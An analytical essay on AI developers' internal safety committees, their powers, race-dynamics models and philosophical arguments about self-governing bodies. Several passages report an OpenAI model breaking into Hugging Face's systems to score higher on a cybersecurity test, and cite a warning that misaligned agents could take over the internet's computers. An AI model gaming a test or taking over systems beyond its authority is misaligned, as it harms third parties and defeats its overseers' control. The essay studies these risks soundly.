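# Whether internal safety committees at AI developers can align private incentives with public interests

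## What is an internal safety committee, and which AI developers have one?

An internal safety committee is a standing body within an AI developer's corporate structure that reviews the risks of the company's AI systems and advises on, approves or blocks decisions about them. Most of these decisions are about whether a new model is safe enough to release to customers and what safeguards it needs first. Some are about training and testing, because a model can cause harm before anyone outside the company has used it. Developers call these bodies groups, councils, forums or trusts, among other names, and the name does not reliably show how much power a body has.

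The best-known examples belong to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Both companies say they have a public mission, and both have investors who expect a return. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asks who at either company can refuse when the mission conflicts with making money. The answer depends partly on company law.

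### Boards, duties and public benefit corporations

A board of directors is the small group of people with legal authority over a company. It hires and fires the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and leaves daily operations to managers. The board delegates much of its detailed work to committees, which are small groups of directors responsible for defined areas. For example, the agreements that allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025 require its commercial company to have separate committees for audit and risk, pay, and nominations and governance. Independent directors must fill all three, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring.

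An independent director has no job at the company and no outside tie strong enough to sway their judgment. The board usually decides which of its own members qualify, as OpenAI's does.

Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with loyalty and care toward those they serve. In an ordinary American company, that means the company and its stockholders, so a director who gave up large profits to benefit strangers would need to explain how the company gained. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors have a wider duty. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, describes an obligation to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

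Balancing is a loose requirement, so two boards could weigh the same risk very differently and both comply. Anthropic acknowledges in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the legal form permits directors to consider the public but does not make them accountable to it or align their incentives with the public's.

OpenAI's commercial arm is also a public benefit corporation, but a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints its directors and can remove them. The nonprofit's directors owe their duty to its charitable mission. Most of them also sit on the commercial board and so have two different duties, so the restructuring agreements require them to take yearly training on the difference.

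### Four places a committee can sit

A body's position in this hierarchy largely settles whom it can overrule.

The lowest-level committees are staff groups that advise management. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is well documented because the company's rules for judging dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework*, describe its work step by step. Staff test a new model and send the group a report on what it can do. The group judges whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, such as the ability to give serious help to someone building a biological weapon. If it has, the group reviews a second report on the planned safeguards. It can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones. The group cannot stop a release, because the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may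 accept whatever risk remains. Management also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group's participation.

A board committee ranks above the chief executive. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, now a committee of the nonprofit's board, oversees safety and security across the organisation and can halt a model's release.

Some companies have a body above the board. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. Anthropic announced that the trust had used this power to appoint Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board. This kind of influence is indirect, because the trustees choose people who will later face a decision about a model, but their power of appointment gives them no vote on that decision.

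A panel of outside advisers is internal only in that the company creates it and decides what to show it. Google announced one, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, in March 2019 and dissolved it less than two weeks later. The council could only advise Google on its AI work. A company can also consult individuals, which is a lighter arrangement. When OpenAI (2024) announced its board committee, it also named two outside consultants, John Carlin and the former cybersecurity official Rob Joyce.

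### How OpenAI's board committee began

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee on May 28, 2024, shortly after the company started training its next major model. Bret Taylor, the board's chairman, led the committee, and the other directors were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Five senior employees also served on it, including the heads of preparedness, safety systems and security. Its first task was to spend 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety processes and then make recommendations to the full board.

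The committee was an odd form of oversight because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, helped review processes he was responsible for, alongside managers who ran them. The committee then reported to a board he also sat on. In its favour, the arrangement gave the directors direct access to the people who understood the technology. When Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, joined the board and the committee that summer, OpenAI still listed Altman as a committee member.

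On September 16, 2024, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* that the committee would become an "independent Board oversight committee" chaired by Kolter. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had joined in June. Altman, Taylor and the five employees were no longer members. Management would now brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and the committee could, together with the full board, delay a release until its concerns were addressed. These changes, made less than four months after the committee was formed, made it a check on management, at least on paper.

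### What six developers have in late 2026

After its 2025 restructuring, OpenAI made the committee part of the nonprofit's board, with authority that extends to the commercial company. Kolter still chairs it and sits only on the nonprofit's board, though he may observe the commercial board's meetings (Fortune, 2025). In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked on AI evaluation for the US government.

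Only part of the committee's written mandate is public. An October 2025 memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general includes the committee's power to halt releases. But the nonprofit board has not published its resolution defining the committee's authority, and Not For Private Gain argues that outsiders therefore cannot tell which decisions count as "safety and security" decisions in practice. This is a serious gap because the committee's veto could be broad or very narrow, depending on what that category includes.

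The staff group's role is clearer on paper, but the document that describes it, the Preparedness Framework, dates from April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. Material updates go to the Safety and Security Committee for oversight under this document, and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees risk for European purposes. The document refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves a deployment. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after one of its unreleased models broke into another AI company's systems, so the division of labour may change.

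Anthropic is harder to classify. According to Anthropic (2026), its Long-Term Benefit Trust advises the board and management on how to increase the benefits of AI and reduce its risks. This role fits the definition of an internal safety committee, but the trust's formal power is to select directors. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. The trustees' backgrounds, which range from law and global health to astrophysics, give his view some support. The astrophysicist is Chris Stubbs, whose appointment Kahn (2026) reported in October in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. It is also unclear who would make the final decision about releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no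 explicit mandate requiring Anthropic's managers to defer to the board on such a release.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has more such bodies but describes them in less detail. Google's annual report on responsible AI (Google, 2026) describes a Launch Review forum, which approves model releases, and an AGI Futures Council, which brings together senior Google managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work.) The council is partly a staff group and partly a board committee, and it advises Google's board and management on long-term opportunities and risks. Google DeepMind (2025) also described an advisory AGI Safety Council led by its co-founder Shane Legg.

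Google's main safety document, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), does not make clear how these bodies fit together. Under the framework, Google releases a model that has reached one of the company's danger thresholds only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. Google does not name that function, and the framework's governance section is a single paragraph. A Substack commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the section thin and criticised the reliance on internal judgment. The criticism seems fair. Google may well have a demanding process, but the framework does not identify who could block a release.

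The 2025 version of Meta's Frontier AI Framework describes a process more than a committee. Planning, evaluation and the final decision can each trigger a "centralized review" that involves senior decision-makers. The framework was still on Meta's website in September 2026, when ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to company policies, detected an edit to the page's news links but not to its substance.

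This report's latest information on Microsoft is from 2024, when the company described a Responsible AI Council under its president and its chief technology officer. Microsoft said a board committee on environmental, social and public policy matters oversaw the programme.

xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, is a subsidiary of the rocket company SpaceX, so the relevant board is SpaceX's. In its *S-1/A*, a filing for its stock market listing, SpaceX told investors that Elon Musk would control the election of the whole board and that the company intended to use exemptions from some of the exchange's governance rules. Directors on any safety committee there would therefore depend on Musk for their seats.

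| Developer | Body | Level | Advises or decides | Published mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Staff | Advises; chief executive or designee decides | Yes, under revision |
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | Nonprofit's board | Can halt a release | Partly; board resolution undisclosed |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Above the board | Elects most directors; otherwise advises | Powers described in prospectus |
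| Google DeepMind | Launch Review forum | Inside the laboratory | Approves model releases | Brief description |
| Google | AGI Futures Council | Senior managers and Alphabet directors | Advises | Brief description |
| Meta | Centralized review | Senior management | Feeds into release decisions | Process described |
| Microsoft | Responsible AI Council (2024) | Senior management | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed for 2026 |
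| xAI | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

Of the bodies in the table, only OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee both sits outside management and has explicit power to stop a release.

### What it would mean for a committee to work

A table like this shows only which companies have committees, and having one is weak evidence about a company's conduct. Aligning private incentives with public interests is more demanding, because it means bringing the company's decisions closer to those an informed public would accept. The public here is everyone who stands to gain or lose from the technology, and "informed" means knowing what the company's own staff know about it.

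Suppose a developer has finished a model, and its tests cannot rule out that the model would help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Management wants to release it now, because another month of work on safeguards would reduce revenue and perhaps lose the company its lead over a rival. If the safety committee insists on the extra month, and people who had seen the test results would have wanted the same, the committee has brought the decision closer to what the public would want. If it studies the results carefully but approves the release as planned, it has not changed the decision. A committee can also be too cautious. If it held back a nearly harmless model for a year, delaying large medical benefits, it would move the company further from what the public would accept.

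This standard is hard to apply because nobody can observe what management would have done without the committee. Managers who expect a refusal may never propose a risky release, so a committee that has never blocked anything could be very effective or ineffective. Nobody has put these decisions to an informed public, whose members would disagree about many of them. The standard is most useful when the danger is grave and the commercial gain from haste is comparatively small, or the reverse.

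A committee that blocks a release changes that decision but not the managers' incentives, so it has to argue the same case again with the next model. A body that can replace directors might change the incentives, if directors come to expect that they will lose their seats for recklessness. Either kind of body is needed only if managers would otherwise accept dangers that the public would refuse.

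## Why might a developer take more risk than the public would accept?

Even a careful, well-informed company can accept dangers that the public would refuse, because it collects most of the money from an early release but bears only part of the damage if something goes wrong. Economists call the damage that falls on others an externality. A small example is the break-in after which OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran that test.

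### The arithmetic of a release decision

Let G be the company's gain from releasing a model now rather than later, and Δp the added chance of a disaster if it does. D is the damage a disaster would do to everyone, and W is the most the company itself can lose. A company that weighs only its own money releases the model now if

G > Δp × W,

while the public would want it to do so only if

G > Δp × D.

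Suppose G = $10 billion, Δp = 1%, W = $500 billion and D = $2,000 billion. The company's expected loss is 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion. That is half of what it stands to gain, so a company that calculates correctly will release the model. But the public's expected loss is 1% of $2,000 billion, or $20 billion, which is twice the company's gain.

With these figures, the company would delay the model out of self-interest once Δp passed 2% (G divided by W), while the public would want a delay once it passed 0.5% (G divided by D). If everyone agrees on the size of the risk, a safety committee would need to correct the company's decision only when Δp is between those two values.

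A developer can lose less than the harm it causes, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns and limited liability protects its shareholders' other assets. The legal economist Steven Shavell named this the "judgment-proof problem" in a 1986 article, arguing that a party unable to pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent that harm. It also has too little reason to buy insurance, since much of the premium would cover losses it would never have had to pay.

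Even developers worth hundreds of billions of dollars could have this problem, because it depends on their wealth relative to the damage they might cause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a group of AI agents as badly aligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet's computers within 6 to 12 months. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expected the figure to grow as models improved.

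Lawsuits can raise W towards D, but only up to the value of a company's assets and only for harm that a court can trace to the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls liability a vital tool that is not enough on its own. Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability.

The model crudely assumes that the public and the company both gain G from an early release. People often value a product at more than they pay for it, so the public could gain more than G, especially in medicine. It could also gain much less if a competitor already sells something nearly as good.

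### What a rival changes

Suppose a rival is about to release a similar model that would cause the same harm with probability q even if the first company waited. Delay then prevents an expected loss of only (1 − q) × Δp × D. With q = 0.6 and Δp × D = $20 billion, that is $8 billion, less than the $10 billion the company would give up by waiting. Even a company that cared about strangers as much as about itself might then release its model.

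That decision would be too quick, because part of the company's $10 billion loss is not a loss to the public. If the company waits, some of its customers will buy from the rival. Suppose this shifts $6 billion of the gain to the rival. The delay then costs the public $4 billion, which is less than the $8 billion of expected harm it prevents. Using the same estimates of the danger and of the rival, a committee would approve the release if it considered only what delay costs the company, but refuse it if it considered what delay costs everyone.

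The companies also partly create q themselves. If two developers each expect the other to go ahead, each has a reason to do so, and both expectations come true. If both waited, neither would lose customers to the other, and the full $20 billion of expected harm would be avoided. This resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if they cooperated. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who said that reducing the risks requires liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" whose costs the public bears.

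### What formal models of a race add

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an influential model of this problem. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the level of "enmity" between teams. If e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, while if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

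Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by L. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can still win by cutting its own safety to just below s − L. Winning that way is worth about s − L to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The follower holds back only if s is at most L/e, so the leader cannot choose a higher safety level without being undercut. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. With the same lead and enmity of 1, the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

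In this calculation, the follower's enmity limits how much safety the leading company can maintain without being overtaken. A longer lead or a less hostile rival would raise that limit, but a committee that persuaded the leader to care only about humanity would not. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that more teams can increase the danger, and that the danger grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities. This last result counts against the view that openness between developers helps by itself.

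*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model with n firms that have equal chances of winning on average. Each firm's expected payoff is the expected safety of the winner multiplied by a number that depends only on n and e. Every firm would therefore gain if they all became safer, but a firm that becomes safer alone is more likely to lose.

More recent work models the race as a game of repeated choices. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which has language models play the game, describes two companies that choose safe or unsafe development in each round. Unsafe development moves a company forward 1.5 steps in a round instead of 1. The race lasts nine rounds on average. At the end, a company that has taken risks may lose its prize and everything it earned along the way.

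*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) works out what happens if each company either always plays safe or never does. The result depends on the chance that a company which never plays safe loses everything:

| Chance of losing everything | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below about 51% | Both companies unsafe |
| About 51% to 92% | Both safe, or both unsafe |
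| Above about 92% | Both safe |

In this game a disaster hurts only the company that caused it, so there is no externality. Competition alone can still make a company accept a 50% chance of ruin, because a safe company expects 5.4 points against an unsafe one, compared with 59 when both are safe. In the experiment, falling behind also drove players towards unsafe choices. A laboratory game is weak evidence about company boards, but it suggests that a committee would face the most pressure when its company was behind.

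Detection can change which team earns more. In *To regulate or not* (2019), an unsafe team may be found out. If it is, it earns nothing that round and the safe teams share the market. For example, suppose two teams compete for a market worth 4 per round, safety costs 1, and the unsafe team is 1.5 times as fast. If nobody checks, the safe team earns 0.6 and the unsafe team 2.4. Once the chance of detection passes 37.5%, the safe team earns more on average.

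*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed continuously while safety research advances in the background. In one equilibrium, the leader moves a certain distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either the research or the rival firm catches up. In another, both firms race. At intermediate levels of danger, either equilibrium can occur, so the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster safety research makes the equilibrium with pauses more likely, but racing remains an equilibrium even when safety can advance almost as fast as capabilities.

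### What a committee can and cannot change

The single company in the earlier example has $10 billion to gain and an expected $5 billion to lose. A committee can influence its decision most directly by changing the company's aim. If the committee can block a release and counts D instead of W, it weighs the $10 billion gain against $20 billion rather than $5 billion, so it blocks the release.

A safety committee might also correct the estimate of Δp, the added risk. Managers who have spent a year building a model have reasons to think well of it. Suppose they estimate the added risk at 1%, but the committee's testers show that it is 3%. The company's own expected loss is then $15 billion, and even a board that cared only about shareholders would wait. But if 1% was correct, better testing would not change the decision, because the company and the public did not disagree about the size of the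 risk.

Executives' personal gains and losses also differ from the company's. A successful launch may bring them money and prestige, while the most they can lose in a disaster is their career and their wealth. A committee can discourage executives from ignoring warnings, for instance by requiring them to sign a written reason for overruling one, or by asking the board to cut their pay.

Timing affects G. A month's delay is expensive once the company has announced a launch date and customers are waiting. If a committee asks for safeguards while the model is still in training, engineers can build them alongside it. Suppose this reduces the cost of waiting from $10 billion to $2 billion. The company would then wait out of self-interest, because $2 billion is less than the $5 billion it expects to lose by not waiting.

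The committee has no authority over the rival. With q = 0.9, a delay by one company would prevent only $2 billion of expected public harm, however independent and well informed its committee was. A committee can try to influence q by setting an example or by making promises that depend on what others do, and Anthropic tried both in 2026.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risk. The first version, from 2023, required stronger safeguards at higher levels of capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In terms of the model above, it promised to act on Δp and D regardless of q.

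Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed that promise on February 24, 2026. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", citing a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME, in a remark reported by Semafor, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

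In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added three reasons:

- **Ambiguous tests.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The tests did not prove that the risk was high either, and laboratory trials took so long that stronger models arrived before they ended.
- **Politics.** Governments had moved slowly on safety and had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
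- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** The research organisation RAND had judged security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible", and likely to need help from national security agencies.

These reasons vary in strength. Uncertainty about a danger is usually a reason for caution, and Anthropic says it did apply the stronger safeguards in the unclear cases. The point about impossible safeguards is better, because a company that promises to pause until it has them would have to stop permanently. The competitive argument has a timing problem, because Anthropic gave up the promise before any rival had forced the choice. It conceded that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it acted because it expected q to be high.

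Anthropic replaced the promise with conditional ones. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors have contained the risk, it will match them, delaying if necessary. The first promise closely resembles the leader's pause in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. The second makes sense in a race where all developers will act safely if they all expect each other to. But the second promise no longer applies if even one relevant competitor is careless, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

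Under the policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally approve each report on the risks of the company's models and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other developers' models already pose, the board and the trust, which usually has no vote, must both explicitly approve the report. This requirement applies to the argument that a company under competitive pressure would find most convenient.

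It is uncertain how firmly those bodies would use that vote. The board approves changes to the policy in consultation with the trust, so neither stopped the company from dropping its promise to pause. Semafor quotes a board member who defended greater flexibility over "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. That also matters for the conditional promises, which can influence a rival only if the rival believes them. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July and kept the appendix on competitors.

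### A six-week delay

By September, Amodei was arguing that the industry had to slow down because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and the Hugging Face attack had shown what badly aligned agents could do. In 2023, he had thought a pause made little sense because researchers could not learn much about dangerous behaviour from such weak models. They could learn much more from current models, so extra time had become useful.

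On November 30, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei described in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) what the company had done without waiting for others. It had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help improve future ones. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if security and alignment were not good enough by January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

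The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagreed about the size of the effect. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the group used its model to estimate that dangerous capabilities would be postponed by a median of 2 to 3 days, though it suspects that this is slightly too low. The figure is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The group expects a larger effect from the 14-day wait, which would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for legislation would postpone full automation by about two months.

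The company can also use the six weeks to reduce Δp, so the benefit may go beyond a few days' postponement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The same article attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to investor pressure. Yet Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day. One morning's trading proves little, but investors evidently did not panic. They may have judged, like the forecasters, that Anthropic would lose little of its position by delaying.

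Whether a company should be more cautious than its rivals depends largely on how they would respond. A comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the case against stopping alone. Suppose Anthropic believes that things have an 80% chance of going well if it moves quickly, and 60% if another developer does. Stopping alone is then a bad bet. The weakness of this argument is that any developer can make it. If each company trusts itself more than the others, none of them stops, even though at most one can be right that it is the safest.

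The case for unilateral delay is that one company's example could lower q. In the earlier illustration, delay was not worth its $10 billion cost when q was 0.6. If the example brought q down to 0.4, delay would prevent $12 billion of expected harm and be worth the cost, even with no allowance for customers who move to a rival. Amodei describes one way this could happen. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front for this to work well, which encourages everyone to race faster, and that the standard it sets is still inadequate.

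In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in September, estimated the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He thinks reducing it to an acceptable level would need domestic and international coordination. But he wrote that developers have "a lot of power" to improve matters alone, by slowing down where necessary and sharing evidence about the risks. That evidence could make coordination easier later.

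Outsiders also need to know that a delay is real. Another LessWrong commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have turned to other work anyway. Anthropic has let in evaluators from METR, an independent testing organisation, who could in principle answer such questions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) after an earlier slowdown that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not "ad hoc decisions". Amodei wrote only that "we" had decided on the delay, so it is also unclear who inside Anthropic was responsible and whether the board or the trust played any part.

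### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want rival AI developers to agree on these limits. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one.

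If every developer kept to such an agreement, q would fall and a company could wait without losing its customers. Developers would need a common measure of capability, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the same measure a week earlier. A shared measure would let companies compare their positions, but it would not settle which safeguards are sufficient, and that judgment decides whether a limit holds anyone back. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), a short commentary that reuses OpenAI's title, the education technology writer Stephen Downes called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

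Earlier, in September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to internal controls and independent audits. Duball reports that the commitment calls for an independent board-level committee to review each company's progress on its controls. President Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

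## Can a body that belongs to a company act for society as a whole?

The White House commitment is based on the assumption that a committee of a company's own directors can protect people outside the company. Political philosophers argued over a similar assumption long before AI, asking whether the members of a trade could govern it for everyone's benefit or would always govern it for their own.

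### Hegel and Durkheim on self-governing trades

In the *Philosophy of Right* (1820), the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel gave trade associations an important moral role. A Corporation, as he used the word, was an officially recognized association of people in one trade, much like a guild, and not a company. It could look after the trade's interests, admit members based on their skill and honesty, help those who fell on hard times and train newcomers.

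Hegel starts from the fact that people in business mostly pursue their own gain. They also benefit others, as a baker feeds customers, but Hegel thought this accidental service was not enough. An association gives its members a common purpose that they know about and choose. It also gives them the respect due to competent people, so they can show some restraint. A trader without that recognised standing has to prove his worth by showing off his success, and there is no limit to how much he can show off. Hegel also expected associations to restrict how members used their skills, to keep them from endangering themselves or others.

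Something similar could happen inside an AI developer. A researcher on a safety committee who earns colleagues' respect by judging risks well, rather than by helping to launch a popular product, has less to lose by opposing a launch. Hegel's mechanism, if it works, changes what people in the company want, so the committee would less often need its veto to restrain managers.

In the 1902 preface to the second edition of *The Division of Labour in Society*, the French sociologist Émile Durkheim argued that only a group whose members worked in an industry could know it well enough to regulate it. He thought economic life had grown much faster than the moral rules for it, so the stronger party won most disputes. In his view, the state could not write the missing rules in enough detail because each industry was specialised and kept changing. He therefore wanted legislatures to set general principles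 and occupational groups to adapt them to each industry. Hawkins (1994) argues that Durkheim's thinking about these groups changed considerably during his life, so the preface gives only one version of it.

Outsiders struggle to follow the AI industry. A developer's staff can know what a new model does months before anyone else, and they design many of the tests that outsiders later read about. But people who know an industry well can still govern it for their own benefit. Adam Smith made this point in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). He thought merchants and manufacturers were often sharper than country landowners, but mainly because they understood their own interests better, not the public's.

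Scale is also a problem, because Hegel and Durkheim both had in mind associations that covered a whole trade. Durkheim wanted each one to unite employers and workers and to have legal authority, and he considered the voluntary associations of his day too weak. A safety committee at OpenAI or Anthropic is much narrower, because its members share an employer as well as a field. The case for self-government therefore fits a profession of AI safety researchers across many companies better than it fits a committee inside one of them.

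### Rules that companies write and governments enforce

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite developed a version for single companies in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They called it enforced self-regulation, an idea Braithwaite had first proposed ten years earlier. It has five steps:

1. The government requires each company to write rules for its own circumstances.
2. A regulator hears from outside groups, then approves the rules or sends them back.
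3. The company employs its own inspectors, who work independently of its managers.
4. If managers overrule the inspectors, the head inspector must tell the regulator.
5. A company that breaks its approved rules breaks the law.

This arrangement uses the knowledge Durkheim valued without relying on the company's goodwill. The company can change its rules quickly as its technology changes, and its inspectors know where to look for trouble. Braithwaite acknowledged that a company might write rules that let it evade the purpose of the law, and that nobody could fully guarantee the inspectors' independence. An overseer can also be captured, meaning that it comes to serve those it oversees. To prevent this, Ayres and Braithwaite wanted public-interest groups to have the same information as the regulator and to take part in the negotiations.

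AI developers have copied about half of this design. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are rules the companies wrote for themselves, and safety committees do some of the inspectors' work. The government's half is much less complete. For example, California's 2025 law on frontier AI penalises a large developer for breaking its own published framework, but no official has to approve the framework first, so a company can avoid a penalty by promising less.

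The industry's latest plan has the same weakness. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) describes the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up to coordinate safety tests and incident reports. The companies say they modelled it on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Austin objects that FINRA works only because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it, while the new authority has no such overseer.

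### Rousseau and Smith on partial bodies

In his *Discourse on Political Economy* (1755), Jean-Jacques Rousseau explained why people who are loyal to a group may still be a danger to everyone else. He thought a person could be a devout priest or a brave soldier and still be a bad citizen. Every large society contains smaller ones, or partial bodies, with their own interests and rules. A partial body's will is general for its members, because it serves them all, but particular for the larger society, because it is only one interest among many.

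If Rousseau is right, Hegel's moral education could succeed and still leave outsiders worse off. An engineer might give up her evenings and turn down a better-paid job because her company's success matters more to her than her own. She would have learned to serve a common good, but it would be the company's. She might even put strangers at risk for the company's sake in ways she never would for her own profit.

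AI developers are especially prone to confusing their own interests with the public's because they have public missions. Employees who think humanity will be safer if their company leads AI development can sincerely regard its commercial success as a public service, as can a rival's employees about their own company. A safety committee of such people could care deeply about humanity and still approve whatever keeps the company ahead.

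Rousseau returned to the subject in *The Social Contract* (1762), arguing that when citizens vote as members of associations, there are in effect only as many votes as associations. If one association becomes large enough to outvote the others, its private interest replaces the public one. He preferred a state without such associations, but if they existed, he wanted many of them, roughly equal in power. The leading AI developers are few and very large, which is close to the arrangement he feared most.

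Smith wrote that members of a trade seldom meet without the conversation ending "in a conspiracy against the public" or a scheme to raise prices. He thought a free country could not ban such meetings, but that the law should do nothing to encourage them. He also thought trade associations were not needed to maintain good work, because the fear of losing customers already made workmen careful.

That last argument is weak when the harm falls on someone who is not a customer. A person who loses their savings in an AI-assisted scam may never have paid the developer anything, so they have no business to take elsewhere. Smith's warning about meetings is stronger, though it applies more to joint bodies of several companies than to a committee inside one. Developers who write safety standards together can choose ones that only the largest of them can afford to meet. But the public may need some of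 these meetings, because developers would also have to talk to each other to slow down together.

### Do the replies to Rousseau work?

Hegel's answer to Rousseau was to put associations under the state. Without supervision, he wrote, they would "ossify" and decline into a system of castes. He also called their aims restricted and finite, in contrast with the state's. Members of an association would elect their officials, but a higher authority would usually help appoint or confirm them, and civil servants would supervise the whole system. Marx's *Critique of Hegel's Philosophy of Right* (1843) quotes the details of this arrangement before attacking them.

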